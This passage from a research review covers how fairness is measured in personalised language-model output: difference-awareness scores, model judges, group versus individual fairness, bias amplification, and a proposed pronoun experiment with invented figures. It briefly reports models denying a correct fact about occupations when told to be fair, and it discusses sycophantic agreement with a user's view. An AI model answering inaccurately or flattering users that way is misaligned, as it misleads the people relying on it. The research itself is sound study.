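| Quality | Gap, original | Gap, with penalty | Average rating, original | Average rating, with penalty |
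|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.85 | 0.57 | 2.64 | 2.67 |
| Detail | 0.82 | 0.64 | 2.52 | 2.38 |
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.58 | 2.59 | 2.56 |

The texts therefore became fairer in people's judgement too, with little loss of quality. Much of the gap remained, although some of what remained must be ordinary variation between texts.

Counting features was a reasonable choice because the number of features was the only measure that consistently tracked people's ratings, for both male and female raters. The researchers also tried length, grammar, redundancy and structure.

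But a count includes padding as well as useful facts. One customer, Noemi, had written only that a games controller was great and arrived as expected. The original program wrote for her that the controller "worked very well". With the penalty, the program wrote a longer text, but its praise for "the feel of the box" was hardly more helpful.

The researchers also guessed customers' gender from their names and left out everyone whose name was unclear, so no conclusions about non-binary customers as a group can be drawn from their results. The switched version of Noemi is only the program's estimate of how gender affects a text, not a real man with her tastes.

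### Tests that expect some answers to differ

COFFEE's condition concerns quality, so it doesn't specify which content should differ. Wang, Phan and colleagues tested judgements about when groups should be treated differently, using eight sets of 2,000 questions. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them the same in the rest. One question describes a clothing shop that bans headwear and asks which item it may refuse to allow. Under American law, the shop may refuse a baseball cap but must accommodate a hijab.

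They use two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where none was called for)

Suppose a model correctly makes a distinction in 600 of 1,000 questions that require one, and makes one in 300 of 1,000 questions that don't. Its difference awareness is 60%, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 300), or 67%. A model that treated everyone identically would score zero on difference awareness, although it could pass most older tests.

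GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Telling models to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse. For example, a model might correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then deny it when told to be fair.

A different prompt can improve difference awareness in newer models. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether a question called for equal or different treatment before answering it. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on four sets of questions, and this method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set. However, correcting a model's first decision didn't always improve its final answer.

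These questions are about groups in general, not the person asking. The two scores could still work for personalised text if someone labelled which requests should be answered differently for different users, though people could dispute those labels. Half of the original question sets openly depend on value judgements, such as whether a profession should try to recruit more Black Americans.

### What each kind of measure misses

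Researchers have measured several other ways personalised text can go wrong. In the table, "helpful adaptation" means a change that serves a minority user better than the default output does.

| Measure | What it compares | What it misses | Would it flag helpful adaptation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | Quality for different groups, or for one user with an attribute switched | Slanted or stereotyped texts of equal quality | Not if quality means usefulness to that user; possibly if it means length or number of features |
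| Stereotype ratings | Whether the difference between two answers reflects a harmful stereotype | Prejudices copied from a user's history, and differences in accuracy | Sometimes, if the judge mistakes a real preference for a stereotype |
| Withheld options | Whether some users miss useful suggestions more often | How the answer presents the suggestions, and options that no answer mentions | Not if the judge knows what is useful to the user |
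| Agreement with the user | Whether the answer moves towards the user's view | Whether the user is right, and stereotypes unrelated to the user's views | Often, if the default ignored a legitimate minority view |
| Skew relative to the listener's data | The lean of the output and the lean of the data | Harm from copying a skew exactly, and poor quality | Not if it matches the user's real preferences; yes if it exaggerates them |

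OpenAI's name tests used stereotype ratings, *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* measured withheld options, and Kelley and Riedl measured agreement with the user. Whichever measure researchers use, the result can depend on whether they signal identity with a name, a label or a dialect, as Tonneau and colleagues found.

The agreement measure is the most likely to penalise helpful adaptation. If a chatbot gives a religious user advice about grief that draws on their faith instead of its secular default, the answer has moved towards the user's view and looks sycophantic. The measure can't distinguish this from endorsing a false belief about vaccines unless someone also checks whether the question has a factual answer.

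Equal quality is the measure closest to the hopeful half of the 2023 claim. If a system understood 90% of requests in mainstream English and 70% in a minority dialect, and adaptation raised the dialect figure to 85%, the disparity would fall from 20 points to 5. But the disparity would also fall if the system got worse at understanding mainstream English. The fair-use conditions described earlier detect this by comparing each group's results with those of a generic model.

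Measures that count only refusals can miss even more. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) tested career advice from GPT-4 and a Llama model. It reports that both gave users equal access whatever their identity, but that the quality of the interaction still differed systematically.

Improving one measure can also worsen another. Islam (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Teacher Alignment for Fair Personalized Text Generation*, had models write persuasive messages about climate change and vaccination for readers of different ages and genders. Islam then tried several ways of reducing unwanted differences, and none was best on all the measures, which were persuasive style, formality, emotion, word associations and how well each message still fitted its reader.

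For climate messages, one method cut the gender gap in formality from 0.071 to 0.007 and the gap in word associations from 0.90 to 0.40. For vaccination messages, it raised the formality gap from 0.035 to 0.045 and the word-association gap from 0.39 to 0.48. Each model wrote only one message for each combination of reader and topic, so chance could explain some of this reversal. Even so, a developer who had tested only the climate messages would have been far too confident that the method reduces bias on other topics.

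### Language models as judges

Researchers often use a language model as the judge, as OpenAI did. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports that a model judge agreed with the majority of human raters in 90.14% of cases, with a kappa of 0.80 (zero is chance agreement and one is perfect agreement).

That is encouraging, but the raters were nine computer science graduate students choosing the more personalised and useful of two answers. A judge can do this task well and still miss unfairness. It might even prefer an answer that makes a stereotyped guess about the user, because it looks more personal.

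Judges have other weaknesses. *Relative Bias* (2025) warns that their scores can vary between runs or change with the wording, layout or order of the answers, and that a judge may itself be biased. Kelley and Riedl randomised the order of the two answers because judges tend to favour the one shown first, and kept the answers similar in length. Repeating the test is no substitute for checking the judge's scores against people's, because a judge with a fixed bias will be consistent too. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) examines this distinction.

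For measuring fairness, it matters most whether the judge makes the same mistakes for every group. If it rates every answer half a point too low, the error disappears when researchers subtract one group's average from another's. But if it underrates only answers in African American Language, the scores will show a false gap or hide a real improvement. Researchers should check how well the judge agrees with human raters separately for each group, preferably using raters from that group.

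### Fair to groups but not to individuals

Equal averages can hide large differences between people. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) measured these differences in film, job and music recommendations made by language models. They used the Gini index, which is zero when everyone gets equally good recommendations and approaches one when a few people get all the good ones.

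For film recommendations from the model GLM-4-9B, the index was 0.13 between groups defined by gender, age and employment, but 0.71 between individuals. For music, the figures were 0.16 and 0.46. A developer who compared only the groups would have thought the film recommendations fairly equal.

The high figure for individuals doesn't necessarily mean that the model treated anyone badly, because some people's next film is hard to predict. Only 37.7% of users got even one matching film among their ten recommendations. The other 62.3% scored zero, which alone puts the index at 0.62 or higher.

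The two kinds of fairness can also conflict. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) treats it as appropriate for a library chatbot to adjust its formality to a user's role at the university. Suppose the chatbot writes formally to every professor and informally to everyone else. If 60% of the men who use it are professors but only 40% of the women are, the share of men who get formal replies will be 20 percentage points higher than the share of women, even though the chatbot treats people in the same role identically.

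Both results are correct. The group comparison may reveal a real problem with who becomes a professor, but changing the chatbot's greetings won't solve it.

### Comparing output with the listener's data

Research on image recognition and captioning offers the nearest methods for comparing output with the listener's data. *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) gives the formula behind the early result on cooking and gender. For two groups, it amounts to this:

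amplification = average over activities of (majority group's share in output − its share in data)

An activity counts as zero if neither group has a majority in the data. A model could therefore learn from perfectly balanced data, produce very skewed output, and still get a score of zero. *DPA* (2024) found the same problem in a later measure.

*Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) introduced that later measure and points out that the original formula mixes up different kinds of amplification. A model may predict a woman too often when an image shows a kitchen, or predict a kitchen too often when it shows a woman. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025) compared captions from 13 models with human-written captions. All 13 models showed less bias than the human captions in the direction from a person's gender to the objects around them, but eight showed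 more bias in the direction from the objects to the person's gender.

Nair and colleagues also showed that counting how often each gender appears with an object can miss bias. They selected human captions in which men and women appeared equally often with a bed, a frisbee or an umbrella, but with different verbs. In the mildest version, 30 of the 50 captions of men with a bed used a form of "lay" and 20 a form of "sit", with the split reversed for women. In the strongest version, the split was 45 to 5. Measures based only on genders and objects detected no bias in any version.

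In their own measure, Nair and colleagues hide the words that reveal gender and train a classifier to guess the gender from the rest of the caption. The measure's score rose from 0.64 for the captions with the mildest skew to 0.89 for those with the strongest. Captions graded by skew are close to what a test of the 2023 claim needs, but they used them to check the measures and didn't adapt a speaker to them.

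### A direct test of the 2023 claim

The following test is a proposal, and all its numbers are invented. It keeps the picture game that Takmaz and colleagues used but changes only the skew in the listeners' data:

1. Collect photographs of engineers and teachers that give no clue to the person's gender, for instance because they show people from behind.
2. Train four copies of one listener on the same photographs and captions, changing only the pronouns. Engineers are "he" in 50%, 60%, 70% or 80% of the captions, and teachers are "she" equally often. With as many engineers as teachers, both pronouns are equally common overall.
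3. Train a simulator for each listener, and adapt the same speaker to each one.
4. Have the speaker describe new photographs of engineers, with teachers among the wrong choices, and count how often it uses "he" when it uses either pronoun.

The speaker has a reason to adapt its pronouns, because "he" helps a skewed listener pick the engineer. Two possible results are:

| "He" in the listener's data | Output if adaptation enlarges the lean | Output if adaptation halves the lean |
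|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64% | 55% |
| 70% | 78% | 60% |
| 80% | 92% | 65% |

The lean is the distance from 50%. In the middle column, the output's lean is 1.4 times the listener's, which is amplification. In the right-hand column it is half as large, which is inheritance. Researchers could summarise either result by fitting a line:

output − 50 = b + k × (data − 50)

Here k measures how strongly the speaker follows the listener's skew, and b is the speaker's skew when the listener's data are balanced. In the table, b is zero and k is either 1.4 or 0.5.

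Using several listeners matters because the speaker has its own biases. Suppose the outputs were 56%, 61%, 66% and 71%. With only the 60% listener, an output of 61% would look like slight amplification. The full set shows that k is only 0.5 and that the speaker's own bias added 6 points.

A straight line is a plausible starting assumption, since *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) found that the share of a racial group in a model's output rose in proportion to its share in the prompt's examples. But the line has to stop when the output reaches 100%. With the 80% listener, the output reaches that limit when its lean is 1.67 times the listener's, so stronger amplification could only be detected with milder listeners.

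The second comparison is with the speaker's default output. Suppose the speaker uses "he" 62% of the time when it isn't adapting to anyone. If its adapted output has half the skew of each listener's data, that output is less skewed than the default for the first three listeners. For the 80% listener, it uses "he" 65% of the time, which is more skewed than the default but much less skewed than the listener's data. That would support the modest version of the 2023 warning without showing any amplification.

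With 1,000 descriptions that contain a pronoun, the margin of error would be about 3 points, just enough to tell 64% from 60%. Researchers would also need to train several copies of each listener, since training the same model twice can give different results. Letting the speaker adapt to the listener directly, instead of through the simulator, would show whether the simulator had distorted the skew. The classifier from Nair and colleagues could find bias that had moved from pronouns into other words.

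Testing whether adaptation can narrow the gap between listeners requires a listener that the default model serves badly, such as one trained on captions in a minority dialect. If adaptation raised that listener's correct picks from 45% to 60%, and a mainstream listener's from 70% to 75%, the gap would shrink from 25 points to 15. Varying the pronouns in the dialect captions would also show whether adaptation could make descriptions both clearer and more biased for the same listener.

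Researchers could test a chatbot by making four versions of a person's stored history, in which 50%, 60%, 70% or 80% of the political remarks favour one side, while keeping the person's name, age and other details the same. They would then rate the political lean of the chatbot's answers on the same scale as the remarks. A stereotype about the person's identity would raise or lower all four ratings, while copying the person's opinions would make the ratings rise with the percentage of remarks favouring that side.
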